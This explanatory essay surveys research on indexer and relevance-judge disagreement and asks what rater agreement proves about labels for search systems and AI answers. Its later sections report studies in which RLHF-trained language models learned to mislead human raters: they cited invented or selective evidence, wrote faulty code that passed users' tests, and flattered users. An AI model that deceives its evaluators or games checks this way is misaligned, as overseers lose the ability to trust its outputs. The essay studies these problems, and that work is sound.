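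If the groups are real, the students may have seen the article from different angles, which random slips would not explain. But this is weak evidence that the article can legitimately be indexed in more than one way. The statistical methods were exploratory, and clustering can produce groups even in data that have none. People also seldom use two of their five terms for synonyms, so most terms in a list would probably complement each other.

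The students weren't professionals either, and Olson and Wolfram warn against generalising from one article and non-expert indexers. *A tale of indexing (in)consistency* (Zhang, 2020) concludes that consistency is possible, but it has the same limits, since students on a graduate course indexed a single article. Students probably know fewer rules and make more slips than trained indexers, so their lists may vary more than professionals' lists would.

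### How much of the disagreement each cause explains

None of these studies divides the disagreement among professionals into noise, policy and plurality. The evidence allows only rough limits.

Slips probably explain a minority of mismatches in a well-run database. By the formula above, omissions alone would reduce agreement to 50% only if each indexer missed a third of the terms that both would accept on reflection. That is far more than the 3% of randomised trials that MEDLINE indexers missed, though trials are easier to recognise than most subjects. Wrong terms also lower agreement, and they may be the main problem for a heading such as *Papilledema*.

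In some cases, a substantial part of the disagreement comes from indexers using different terms for the same concept. Counting concepts instead of terms reduced disagreement over the Finnish book on industrial disputes by about a third, though some of that reduction may reflect different policies on how specific terms should be.

People also disagree when they don't have to choose any words. *MATCH* (2026) describes a system that tags scientific articles with concepts, and a test in which two experts in each field judged whether its tags were relevant. The experts disagreed on 24% of their judgments. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87 in biochemistry but only 0.22 in mathematics. With two people per field, one unusual expert could account for a low score. But differences in vocabulary or in the number of tags can't explain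 these disagreements, because the system chose the tags.

Disagreement caused by policy is hardest to separate from disagreement caused by plurality. Low agreement between organisations is consistent with a difference in policy, but Reich and Biever found it difficult to analyse cases in which indexers had recorded different concepts. An indexer's choice of concepts depends partly on how many topics they mean to cover and partly on what they find significant, and the finished list doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

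To measure plurality, a researcher could show two indexers both of their lists and ask about each mismatch. The mismatch is noise if an indexer admits to having missed a topic, and it comes from policy if an indexer cites a rule. It is legitimate plurality if both understand the same rules and each still has a good reason for a different term.

These questions matter even more for preference labels. When one indexer chooses *sowing date* and another chooses *planting date*, the terms suggest that they differed only in wording, but preference labels offer no such clue.

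## Does agreement show that the labels are good?

Agreement can be as hard to interpret as disagreement. Two people may give a document the same terms, or prefer the same answer, because both judged well or both made the same mistake. Libraries and AI developers still often take agreement as a sign of quality, partly because anyone with two sets of labels can calculate it without deciding which labels are right.

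Iivonen points out that consistency measures how alike actions are, not how good they are. In her example, two ice fishers are highly consistent when they ignore the warnings, set out at the same time from the same bay, and both fall through weak ice. A driver who tries to overtake every car with an 80 km/h sticker, even when passing is dangerous, is also highly consistent.

Few indexers work that badly, and when trained people agree, there is usually some reason. Consistency could therefore still be a useful but imperfect sign of good indexing.

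### Cooper's objection

The best-known criticism of this idea is Cooper's *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?* (1969). Cooper stated two hypotheses about how consistency might be connected with the quality of indexing, then gave a counterexample that refuted both. His mathematical analysis of the counterexample suggested that the relation between consistency and successful searching was subtler than expected. He concluded that measurements of consistency would have "little meaning as clues to indexing quality" until somebody derived equations for that relation.

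Consistent indexing can be less useful than inconsistent indexing, as an invented example (not Cooper's) shows. Half the people who want articles about cars search for *cars*, the other half search for *automobiles*, and the system finds only exact matches. If two indexers both label an article *motor vehicles*, they agree completely, but none of these people find it. If one indexer writes *cars* and the other writes *automobiles*, they have no terms in common, but everyone can find the article as long as the catalogue keeps both.

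In most catalogues, only one indexer handles each document, so the table also gives the share of searchers who would find the article if the catalogue held just one of the two lists, chosen at random.

| First indexer | Second indexer | Agreement | Searchers served by one list | Searchers served by both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *motor vehicles* | *motor vehicles* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *cars* | *cars* | 100% | 50% | 50% |
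| *cars* | *automobiles* | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| *cars*, *automobiles* | *cars*, *automobiles* | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Indexers can agree perfectly on labels that help all searchers, some of them, or none. If half the searchers look under *cars*, one indexer's list with that term serves that half, whether or not a second indexer would have written the same thing.

To make the example a little more realistic, suppose 60% of searchers use *cars* and 40% use *automobiles*. Each indexer picks one of the two terms, choosing *cars* with probability *p*. Two independent indexers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and a single list serves, on average, a share 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) of searchers. If indexers choose *cars* 60% of the time, as searchers do, both figures are 52%. Now suppose the library requires all indexers to use the same term. Agreement rises to 100% whichever term it picks,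 but service rises to 60% if the rule favours *cars* and falls to 40% if it favours *automobiles*. A manager who looked only at agreement would think both rules equally successful.

A librarian could fairly object that a decent catalogue uses a thesaurus to redirect people who type *cars* or *automobiles* to the preferred term, *motor vehicles*. The two indexers who chose that term then help all of these searchers, even though their label had seemed useless, while an indexer who writes *cars* hides the article from them. This is a good argument for consistency and much of the reason for having a controlled vocabulary, but it depends on the redirection, which an agreement score doesn't measure.

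Soergel's conclusion in *Indexing and retrieval performance* fits both versions of the example. He argues that the success of a search depends chiefly on how well the indexing matches what the specific query requires and how well the searcher adapts the query to the system. Agreement between two indexers measures neither of these.

### How indexers can be wrong together

Indexers may agree because they all take the same shortcut. The entry on *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* notes that superficial indexing that relies too much on titles tends to be consistent but bad. Suppose the aid agency had called its garden report *Healthier Villages*. Two hurried indexers might both write *villages* and *public health*, and score 100% for agreement. Two careful indexers who read the report would probably score lower, because they would find more subjects to choose from. An employer who paid a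 bonus for agreement would then be rewarding the hurried pair.

The entry also notes that bad training can have the same effect. Indexers who have all learnt the same mistaken rule will apply it consistently, and a supervisor who learnt it too won't notice the mistake.

Golub and colleagues cite three studies in which automated indexing tools assigned many wrong terms but also added, on average, one appropriate term per document that human indexers had missed. The studies don't show that every indexer would have missed those terms, so they only suggest that indexers overlook the same ones. They do show that a human indexer's list can be a poor standard even when it is the only one available.

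According to Golub and colleagues, Medelyan and Witten aimed for an automatic indexing program that was as consistent with a group of indexers as the indexers were with each other. That is a sensible target for software meant to fit into an existing catalogue. But a program could meet it by copying the indexers' habits, including the bad ones, and a program that indexed better than they did might miss the target.

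### Why agreement might still predict successful searches

*Inter-Linker Consistency in the Manual Construction of Hypertext Documents* (Furner, Ellis and Willett, 1999) sets out the usual reasoning for treating consistency as a clue to quality. If professional indexers can't agree on the terms for a document, a searcher is unlikely to guess which terms the indexer used, and so will often fail to find the document. In this reasoning, the second indexer in a consistency study stands in for the searcher.

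In *Automatic Indexing*, an older survey for the US National Bureau of Standards, Stevens considered a searcher who asks for documents that carry three particular terms. Suppose that for each term the searcher thinks appropriate, there is a 50% chance that the indexer assigned it. The search returns a document only if the indexer assigned all three. If the three assignments are independent, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the searcher would miss seven out of every eight documents wanted.

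This alarming result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the terms are independent. Terms are independent if knowing that an indexer assigned one gives no information about whether they assigned another. In practice, some documents are plain and others are obscure. Suppose half the documents are plain, and the indexer matches each of the searcher's three terms with 80% probability in plain documents and 20% in obscure ones. The average for a single term is still 50%, but the searcher finds 51.2% of the plain documents and 0.8% of the obscure ones. That is 26% overall, about twice what the simple calculation predicts.

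Stevens also reported a test that can be used to check this. It consisted of 700 simulated three-term searches of about 20 items, which people had indexed with a vocabulary of fewer than 100 terms. When searchers used one term to look for an item they would have given that term, they had a 58.4% chance of finding it if somebody else had indexed it. With three terms, the chance was 26.4%. If the terms were independent, it would have been 0.584³, or 19.9%, so adding terms did lower the chance, but by less than the simple calculation implies. With so few items, a handful of unusually clear or obscure ones could have moved the result either way.

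The 50% in the calculation also has to be the chance that one person used a term given that the other did, and Hooper's measure gives a lower figure. If two lists are of equal length and Hooper's measure is 50%, each person used two thirds of the other's terms. Cubing two thirds gives about 30%, while cubing 50% gives 12.5%. So cubing a published Hooper's score does not give the share of documents that a searcher would find.

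A searcher who accepted any of the three terms, rather than requiring all three, would find 87.5% of the wanted documents under the same assumptions, but also more unwanted ones. Even a search that requires all three can return mostly unwanted documents. Stevens quotes O'Connor's calculation for a system that assigns each term wrongly as often as correctly. Half the papers under each term then don't belong there, and if the errors are independent, only an eighth of the papers found under all three terms belong under all three.

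A more basic problem is that the searchers in Stevens's test had also done the indexing. Each of them in effect used their own terms to look for an item in someone else's index. Tinker's work, which Stevens cites, likewise assumed that an indexer is a potential searcher, and put the average chance of retrieval at 6.5% to 36%. If the searchers are also the indexers, agreement between indexers has to predict retrieval, because the two figures measure nearly the same thing. In the *motor vehicles* example, both indexers would find the article every time.

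### Leonard's evidence and a test that did not repeat it

A better test would compare indexers' consistency with search results. Leonard made this comparison in his doctoral research and found that high consistency seemed to go with effective retrieval. His *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (1977) then reviewed the wider research on agreement. Cataloguing researchers later cited findings like his as a reason to make subject headings more uniform.

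His result is a serious reply to Cooper, because a counterexample shows only that consistency and quality can diverge, not that they often do. In a well-run system with a decent vocabulary, they may usually go together. But they can be associated even if consistency does not improve quality. A document with one plain subject is easy to index and easy to search for, so it will score well on both consistency and quality. The 80% and 20% documents above would produce this pattern. If a library forced its indexers to agree about the obscure documents, consistency would rise, but the documents would be no plainer and searches might not improve at all.

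Furner and colleagues at Sheffield looked for the same association in a different task, linking related paragraphs in a hypertext. They divided 25 students equally among five documents of 23 to 347 paragraphs and asked them to link any paragraphs whose contents they thought were related. The students agreed very little. For one way of representing the links, the median similarity was 0.03 and the mean was 0.12 on the Dice coefficient, which has the same formula as Rolling's measure. A few pairs of students who linked a journal article reached 0.50.

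Ellis, Furner and Willett (1996), in *On the creation of hypertext links in full-text documents*, ran searches in these linked documents and compared the success of the searches with the consistency of the links. They could not draw conclusions like those from the studies of indexing. This doesn't refute Leonard, because links aren't index terms, and when nearly all the scores are close to zero there may be too little variation for an association to appear. But the association isn't safe to assume in a new task such as judging AI answers.

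### Counting important terms, and doing without an answer key

One response to Cooper is to improve the measure. *Indexing consistency and quality* (Zunde and Dexter, 1969), published in the same journal issue as Cooper's paper, gives a higher score to indexers who agree on the more important terms. It uses fuzzy sets, in which an item can belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1.

A simplified version, which isn't their formula, shows the effect. Suppose *domestic gardens* in the garden report has a weight of 1 and each of the other six terms has 0.5. The weights add up to 4, and the two indexers share a term of weight 1, so they score 25%. If they had shared only a minor term, they would have scored 12.5%. Hooper's measure gives 14% in both cases. The weighted score is a better guide to whether the indexers saw the same main subject.

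A weighted measure helps less with shared errors, because somebody has to supply the weights. If the weights reflect how many indexers chose each term, *motor vehicles* will get full weight in the example where no searcher uses it. If they reflect what searchers want, the measure starts to capture quality, but this is because of the information about searchers, and agreement adds little.

Zunde and Dexter treated consistency, quality and exhaustivity as separate quantities and compared them. They also concluded that the information gained by having a group index a document follows a pattern like that of word frequencies, where a few items account for much of the total and many others are rare. If so, later indexers still add information, though less and less. Some of the rare terms will be mistakes, but others will be terms like *automobiles*, which one indexer thought of and another did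 not.

According to Golub and colleagues, Rolling's *Indexing consistency, quality and efficiency* (1981) defined the quality of indexing as how accurately it represents a document's content, and its effectiveness as whether a search finds the document every time it is relevant. Rolling showed that consistency, quality and effectiveness don't necessarily rise and fall in proportion. *Motor vehicles* accurately describes an article about cars, so by these definitions the two indexers who used it produced high-quality but ineffective indexing.

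Yet Rolling also suggested using consistency to judge quality in working systems that have no answer key. This is more practical, because making an answer key takes experts, time and an argument about every borderline term, while having a second indexer repeat the work takes only an afternoon. But without an answer key, nobody can check whether consistency is a good substitute for one in those systems.

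### Is consistency at least necessary?

Soergel took a position between Cooper's and the everyday use of consistency. According to Golub and colleagues, he held that indexing can't be highly correct without being highly consistent, but that consistent indexing may still be wrong, so consistency should not be the main indicator of correctness.

If this is right, a low consistency score proves that something is wrong, although a high score proves little. This reasoning is sound as long as each document has one correct set of terms. Suppose the correct set for a document has nine terms, and two indexers use nine terms each, with six in common. They score 50% on Hooper's measure. Together they have used twelve different terms, and at most nine can be correct, so at least three are wrong. We can conclude this without knowing which nine terms are correct.

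But if twelve terms are defensible and the policy requires indexers to choose nine, both lists may be faultless, so a score of 50% doesn't show that either indexer made a mistake. Soergel's claim therefore depends on there being something close to a single correct set of terms, at least for documents like this one.

He could reply that, under a sufficiently exact policy, the document either should or should not be found under each term in the vocabulary. The correct list would then contain every term it should be found under. For this document, that list would have twelve terms, and each indexer has left out three. Whether perfect correctness implies perfect agreement therefore depends on what "correct" means. If a correct list is one that contains no wrong terms, indexers can disagree and both be correct. If it must also contain every right term, there is only one correct list, so indexers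 who are both correct must agree.

The second meaning is coherent but demanding. It suits a policy like the Library of Congress rule that a topic needs to fill a fifth of a work, where the main difficulty is applying the rule properly. It is much less suited to a policy such as "choose the terms most useful to planners", because two well-informed people may choose different terms and the policy doesn't settle which of them is right. The entry on consistency in knowledge organisation makes a similar but broader criticism that research on consistency seems to assume an objectively best indexing that most indexers come close to, and so overlooks the indexer's choice of what is important for a particular service.

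Low consistency is therefore a good reason to look at the labels, but it doesn't show by itself that any of them is wrong.

### What agreement between raters can prove

The same logic applies to raters, and the arithmetic is simpler because they usually choose between two answers. Suppose each pair of answers does have a better one, and two raters agree on 70% of pairs. On the other 30%, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 85%. It could be as low as 15%, because they might both be wrong on every pair where they agree.

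Developers could point out that raters who judge independently will mostly be right. This is surely true on many questions, but the raters' agreement can't confirm it. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability *p*, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 58% when *p* is 70% and also when *p* is 30%, so the agreement rate is the same whether raters tend to see through a bad answer or tend to fall for it.

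Collecting more labels per item helps when raters are usually right, but it can reinforce a mistake that most of them share. If a developer asks five raters about each pair and keeps the majority's choice, the majority is right 84% of the time when each rater is right 70% of the time. When each rater is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time, and the developer has paid five times as much for worse labels.

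Only an unusual question would mislead most raters, but an AI system may be rather good at supplying one. A wrong answer can be fluent, well organised and confidently worded. A language model rewarded for pleasing raters will also tend to produce answers they like, including ones whose faults they don't notice.

### Experiments on mistakes that raters share

Confidence can mislead people who rate answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared people's overall scores for AI answers with the particular faults people found in them. The overall scores reflected most kinds of fault but gave too little weight to factual errors. Hosking and colleagues then had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People were more likely to overlook factual errors in assertive answers.

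The second finding is more troubling because it means that clearer instructions would not be enough. If people merely cared too little about facts, a developer could tell them to care more or ask them about facts directly. But these people were asked directly about factual errors, and the tone of the answer still influenced them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems, all with known correct results, and people had between three and ten minutes to judge whether an output was right. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the reading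 questions and 18.3% for the programs. Some of the trained models' answers cited invented or selective evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed the tests people wrote to check them.

The people in this experiment worked under a time limit. They would have caught more of the errors if they'd had a whole day, so the figures can't be applied to every rating project. But many raters do work quickly, and the outputs of current models can be much longer and harder to check than the ones in this experiment.

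Flattery has a similar effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. This happened in a minority of cases, but a majority vote doesn't remove those cases when most raters find the flattering answer more convincing.

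*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how flattery affects the people who receive it. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

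These participants may have liked the answers, in which case their ratings accurately reported their preferences. But the ratings were poor evidence of whether the answers had helped them. Rolling's indexers had a comparable problem, since a term can describe a document accurately and still not help someone who needs that document.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, tests with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results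 than to this minority view, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

A preference for longer answers is harder to judge. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Does style matter?* (2024), analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. When they added the length and formatting of the answers to the statistical model that ranks the systems, length had the largest influence of the features they tested, and some small models that wrote long answers dropped in the ranking. A longer answer is often better because it contains more, as the first diabetes answer did. A preference for length is an error only when the extra words add nothing, and votes alone don't show when that happens.

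### What raters cannot see

Raters may also agree because they all lack the same information. Golub and colleagues describe three kinds of relevance that Soergel considered central to good indexing. A document has topical relevance if it can help answer the question. It is pertinent if the person who asked can also understand and apply it. It has utility if it adds something useful to what that person already knows.

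These distinctions apply to the diabetes answers. A rater can easily see that both answers are about food and type 2 diabetes. Whether the daughter could apply the advice is partly a guess, and whether it would tell her anything new is almost entirely a guess, since she may have read three leaflets already. Ten raters might agree that the page on food groups is the more useful answer, but they would all be guessing about someone they don't know, so their agreement would show that they imagine her in the same way.

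To find out whether raters share a mistake, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of raters. Wen and colleagues had it because their tasks had known answers. A developer can create a similar check by adding pairs of answers in which one is confident but false and the other is hesitant but true, then counting how often raters choose the false one. This catches factual errors, but for advice the evidence has to come from what happens afterwards, such as whether people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were willing to mend a quarrel, or whether the daughter's father changed what he ate.

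## Can judges who disagree still show which search system is better?

Developers often only want to know which of two systems gives better answers overall, not which answer to a particular question is right. Labels that people disagree about might be good enough for that comparison. Researchers have tested this idea on search systems since the 1960s, using relevance judges, who decide whether a retrieved document is relevant to a search request. These judges disagree about as often as indexers do.

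Researchers usually compare search systems using a test collection, which contains documents, requests, and a record of which documents a judge found relevant to each request. They run every system on the same requests and use the record to score its precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that it retrieved). Another judge would produce a different record and therefore different scores, but the comparison still holds if the systems rank in the same order.

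### A test that ended in an argument

*Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes the first recorded attempt at such a test, which Gull reported in 1956. It compared a US military agency's subject headings with Documentation Inc.'s system of single words that searchers could combine. Each group indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched for 98 requests and judged which of the retrieved documents were relevant. Their judgments differed so much that they argued about relevance instead of comparing the systems. Each group then reconsidered the documents the other had accepted and added some to its own list, but they still agreed on only 30.9%, and the test went no further.

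Sanderson (2010) reports in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* that the two groups had interpreted the requests differently and that one took a more liberal view of relevance. Oversights alone can't easily explain the result, because a group that had missed a document could have accepted it when the other pointed it out. But the groups were competitors, so neither had much reason to concede.

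In Saracevic's view, researchers learnt from this never to use more than one judge to set the standard for a test. Cyril Cleverdon, who led influential early tests at Cranfield in England, decided to centralise the judgments for his collections. A single judge holds every system to the same standard, but researchers can't tell how the systems would have done under a different judge.

### Replacing one judge with another

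Researchers can test this by scoring the same search results again with someone else's judgments. Lesk and Salton (1968), in *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*, had eight people write 48 requests and judge 1,268 abstracts on library and information science against them. Each person then judged the abstracts against six requests that somebody else had written. The original and second judges agreed on 30% of the relevant documents. Lesk and Salton ranked three search techniques using the original judgments, the second judgments, only the documents both judges had accepted, and all the documents either had accepted. The order was the same all four times. However, three techniques can finish in only six orders, so this was a fairly easy test.

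Cleverdon ran a harder test in 1970, with 19 ways of indexing the same collection. Three experts in aerodynamics judged the documents retrieved for 42 questions, and he compared the rankings of the indexing methods based on their judgments with the original ranking. The correlations were .92, .92 and .94, where 1 means an identical order.

Burgin's 1992 experiment used 100 queries about cystic fibrosis and four sets of judgments, including one from other researchers in the field and one from a medical bibliographer. The four sets agreed on 40% of relevant documents. Burgin found no noticeable differences between the sets in average retrieval performance, but found many for individual queries.

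The best-known experiments are in Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. They used material from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the first experiment, two extra judges reassessed documents for 49 requests, and Voorhees used the different judgments to rank 33 search techniques. In the second, judges at another institution assessed more than 13,000 documents for 50 requests, and she ranked 74 techniques.

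Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, which is Hooper's measure applied to documents instead of index terms. The overlap was 30% in the first experiment and 33% in the second, yet the rankings of search systems changed little. The 30% is lower than the overlap between pairs of judges because it counts a document as shared only if all three judges accepted it. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019) reports overlaps of 42% to 49% for pairs of judges in the same collection.

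To compare two rankings, Voorhees used Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten systems form 45 pairs, so if two neighbours swap places and nothing else changes, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or .96. NIST reports a mean tau of .938 between rankings based on different sets of judgments, so about 3% of pairs changed order. With 33 systems, that is about 16 of 528 pairs. Many researchers follow Voorhees in treating rankings with a tau of at least .9 as equivalent.

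The scores were much less stable than the rankings. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports that Voorhees estimated a ceiling for them of 65% precision at 65% recall, by scoring one judge's list of relevant documents as if it were a search result against another judge's list. A system that matched one judge perfectly would therefore seem to make many mistakes when another judge scored it.

### Why averages can hold steady

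Judges often differ in how strict they are. A strict judge accepts fewer documents, which lowers every system's precision but may leave the systems in the same order. Lesk and Salton also found that judges disagreed mostly about documents that the systems ranked low. Documents at the top of a list tended to resemble the request most closely, so they were easier to judge, and they had the most influence on the scores.

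Averaging over many requests also helps. Suppose, in an invented example, that system A beats system B by 5 percentage points on every request when a typical judge scores them. A second judge's opinions change this gap on each request by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the changes are normally distributed, the second judge will put B ahead on 40% of the requests.

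Over many requests, the random changes partly cancel. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the average gap over *n* requests is 20/√*n*. For 50 requests, this is 2.8 points, and the second judge would put B ahead overall only 4% of the time. The table shows this chance for other gaps and numbers of requests.

| True gap between the systems | 1 request | 10 requests | 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
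| 10 points | 31% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 40% | 21% | 4% |
| 1 point | 48% | 44% | 36% |

The second judge is equally unreliable in every cell, so whether a ranking can be trusted depends on how far apart the systems are and how many requests the test includes, as well as on how much the judges disagree.

This calculation assumes that the second judge doesn't favour either system. If that judge likes long documents and B tends to return them, the average change might be 8 points in B's favour. B would then lead by 3 points, and testing more requests would only make the wrong result look more certain.

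### Harter's objection

Judges could introduce a bias of this kind if they all lack knowledge that real searchers have. Harter argued in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (1996) that researchers knew relevance judgments varied widely but had left the effects on their tests "almost completely unstudied". He knew of the experiments by Lesk and Salton, by Cleverdon, and by Burgin, but Saracevic reports that he mostly dismissed them because they did not involve the variables associated with real users.

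Saracevic counted only seven experiments on the question by 2008 but thought it wrong to dismiss them. Voorhees's work, which appeared after Harter's article, answers the complaint that nobody had studied the problem on a large scale. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about users, because if two hired judges misunderstand searchers in the same way, replacing one with the other won't expose the mistake.

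The choice of judge can affect how systems rank, even among people who take the task seriously. Sanderson describes a study by Bailey and colleagues that compared experts who knew the documents well, other experts in the subject, and test participants who were not experts. The two expert groups ranked the systems similarly, but the non-experts' ranking differed from that of the experts who knew the documents best. The results for Voorhees's judges may therefore not apply when one kind of judge replaces another.

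### When the order changes

Systems with similar scores are the easiest to rank in the wrong order. In a 1996 experiment that Saracevic describes, Wallis and Thom compared two techniques on seven queries. The judges agreed on 48% of relevant documents, more than in Lesk and Salton's experiment, but the ranking of the techniques changed depending on whose judgments were used. The techniques' scores were close in every set of judgments. Based on the table above, one would expect such a change in ranking with a small gap and few queries.

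A high correlation across many systems can also hide mistakes about the best ones. Soboroff and colleagues built a set of judgments without human input by picking documents at random from those that the systems commonly retrieved and treating them as relevant. According to Sanderson, the resulting ranking correlated relatively well with the ranking from human judgments, but it put the most effective systems in the middle or near the bottom. Later researchers pointed out that the method ranked systems by how similar they were to one another. An excellent system that finds documents the others miss would therefore score badly. Since even random judgments can separate many weak systems from ordinary ones, a good overall correlation is not strong evidence that the judgments can identify the best system.

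The order can also change when researchers count only highly relevant documents. In a 2001 study of web searches, Voorhees found that the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general. Her three judges agreed on the best page or pages for a request only 34% of the time. Saracevic treats this as a significant exception to the finding that rankings are stable. But the ranking changed because Voorhees changed what she was measuring, which could happen even if every judge agreed. A developer who switches from asking raters for the more informative answer to asking for the more actionable one could also get a different winner.

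Recent requests leave more room for interpretation than those in the older collections. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues had eight academics reassess documents from a 2019 TREC test, with two judges per request. The requests were short web queries that didn't explain what the searcher wanted, and the judges used four grades of relevance. Their grades overlapped with the originals by only about 15%, or a little under half when reduced to relevant and not relevant. The new and original grades still ranked the systems similarly, with a tau of about .88 to .90.

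One query asked for the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that cerebral palsy causes. One judge imagined a person who wanted to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister. The other imagined someone who already knew the medical definitions and needed only the connection between the two conditions, so this judge marked almost no documents as relevant. Parry and colleagues regard both readings as valid. The average ranking of systems can stay much the same despite such a difference, but it can't show which documents this searcher should have received.

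Repeated use of the same judgments can also make high scores misleading. Parry and colleagues scored their own judges against the 2019 judgments as if the judges were a search system. The best result was 0.81 out of a perfect 1, while the leading search systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored much above 0.81 might only have learnt the original judges' preferences. Some systems based on large language models also fell in the ranking under the new judgments.

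### Judges who disagree with themselves

Some of the disagreement between judges comes from each judge's own inconsistency. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, looked for copies and near copies of documents in TREC collections, such as a news story that an agency had sent out twice. One judge normally handled all the documents for a request, so different verdicts on two copies usually meant the judge had been inconsistent.

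Among pairs in which the judge had accepted at least one copy, the verdicts differed in 15% to 19% of cases when the choices were relevant and not relevant. With three grades of relevance, they differed in as many as 24% of cases in one collection. Most of the inconsistencies in the three-grade collections were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant".

On the two-grade scale, judges' first and second judgments overlapped by 81% to 85%, compared with 42% to 49% for pairs of different judges in Voorhees's first experiment. This suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from lasting differences in how they understand relevance. But the comparison is rough, because the collections differ and judges may have remembered the first copy of a document when they saw the second. In a 1964 experiment that Saracevic summarises, people judged documents by their own interests twice,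 a month apart, and agreed with themselves only 54% of the time when they had the full text, though their interests may have changed in between.

Judges were more likely to contradict themselves when they had assessed many other documents between two copies of the same one. In one collection, Scholer and colleagues found an average of 133 documents between copies that received different verdicts and 32 between copies that received the same verdict. Judges also tended to repeat the verdict they had just given. In another collection, they judged 20% of documents relevant overall, but 42% of those that came immediately after one they had judged relevant. The researchers found the same tendency when they looked only at copies with inconsistent verdicts, which suggests that it didn't arise just because relevant documents were next to each other in the list.

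Judges' standards may drift as they work, which could affect how systems rank. Scholer and colleagues ranked systems separately using the relevant documents from the first and second halves of the judging. The correlation between the two rankings (tau) was only .40 to .70, depending on the collection. Splitting the judgments at random gave much closer rankings in most collections. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because the two halves often contained documents from different sources. Still, the result is a reason to mix the order in which people see items, so that any drift doesn't affect one type of item more than another.

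### Language models as relevance judges

Researchers also test whether a language model can replace the human judge. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) proposes a minimum tau of .9, because tau was about that high in Voorhees's second experiment when one group of people replaced another. Earlier studies typically reported values above .85 for language models, including .86 for GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The models often gave higher grades than people did, but a judge who is equally generous to every system doesn't necessarily change how the systems rank.

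Newer results depend on how researchers score the systems. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on Brazilian Portuguese documents, rankings based on language models' judgments had a tau of .79 to .87 with the reference ranking when the score was precision over the first ten results. That is below the proposed minimum, but one person's judgments also changed the ranking, moving the third-place system to ninth. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes other Portuguese tests in which rankings remained stable on measures that depend on where relevant documents appear in the list, but not on precision or recall over ten results.

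The exceptions for human judges reappear when language models do the judging. A large comparison by Upadhyay and colleagues, which *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* also describes, found high correlations between average rankings but lower ones for individual requests. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites correlations of .8 or higher across all systems, and an experiment in which tau fell to about .51 among the 20 best. At that level, roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems are in the opposite order. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites work by Clarke and Dietz in which language models failed to identify the best systems reliably. The rankings are therefore fairly reliable when the systems differ a lot, but not reliable enough to choose between the best ones.

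Language models may also share weaknesses with the systems they judge. If a judge and a search system favour the same irrelevant documents, adding more requests won't correct the result. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests how models normally used to reorder search results perform as judges. Soboroff advises against using language models to judge relevance for TREC-style tests in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024).

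### From search systems to AI answers

These experiments suggest that a developer who compares two chatbots on many requests may learn which one raters prefer on average, even if the raters often disagree about particular answers. This is most likely to work if one chatbot is clearly better and the raters don't share a bias towards the other. The search experiments can't show how often preference labels meet these conditions.

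Consistent rankings of search systems are weaker evidence that the labels are good enough to train a model, because the model has to make individual decisions. Roegiest and McNulty had nine lawyers mark passages on five topics in 50 contracts, then trained separate models on each lawyer's labels. On 20 new contracts, the models' choices overlapped by 59% to 68% on average, compared with 61% to 70% for the lawyers, so training had not removed the disagreement. The models may have learnt some of their lawyers' habits, but they copied the lawyers imperfectly, and some of their disagreement could have come from having too few training examples.

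Averaging also can't show which answer is better for a single request. Suppose raters prefer one chatbot's answers on 60% of a thousand health questions. The developer has some reason to think that this chatbot is better overall, but still doesn't know whether the daughter who asked about diabetes should get the page of information or the three changes to make this week.

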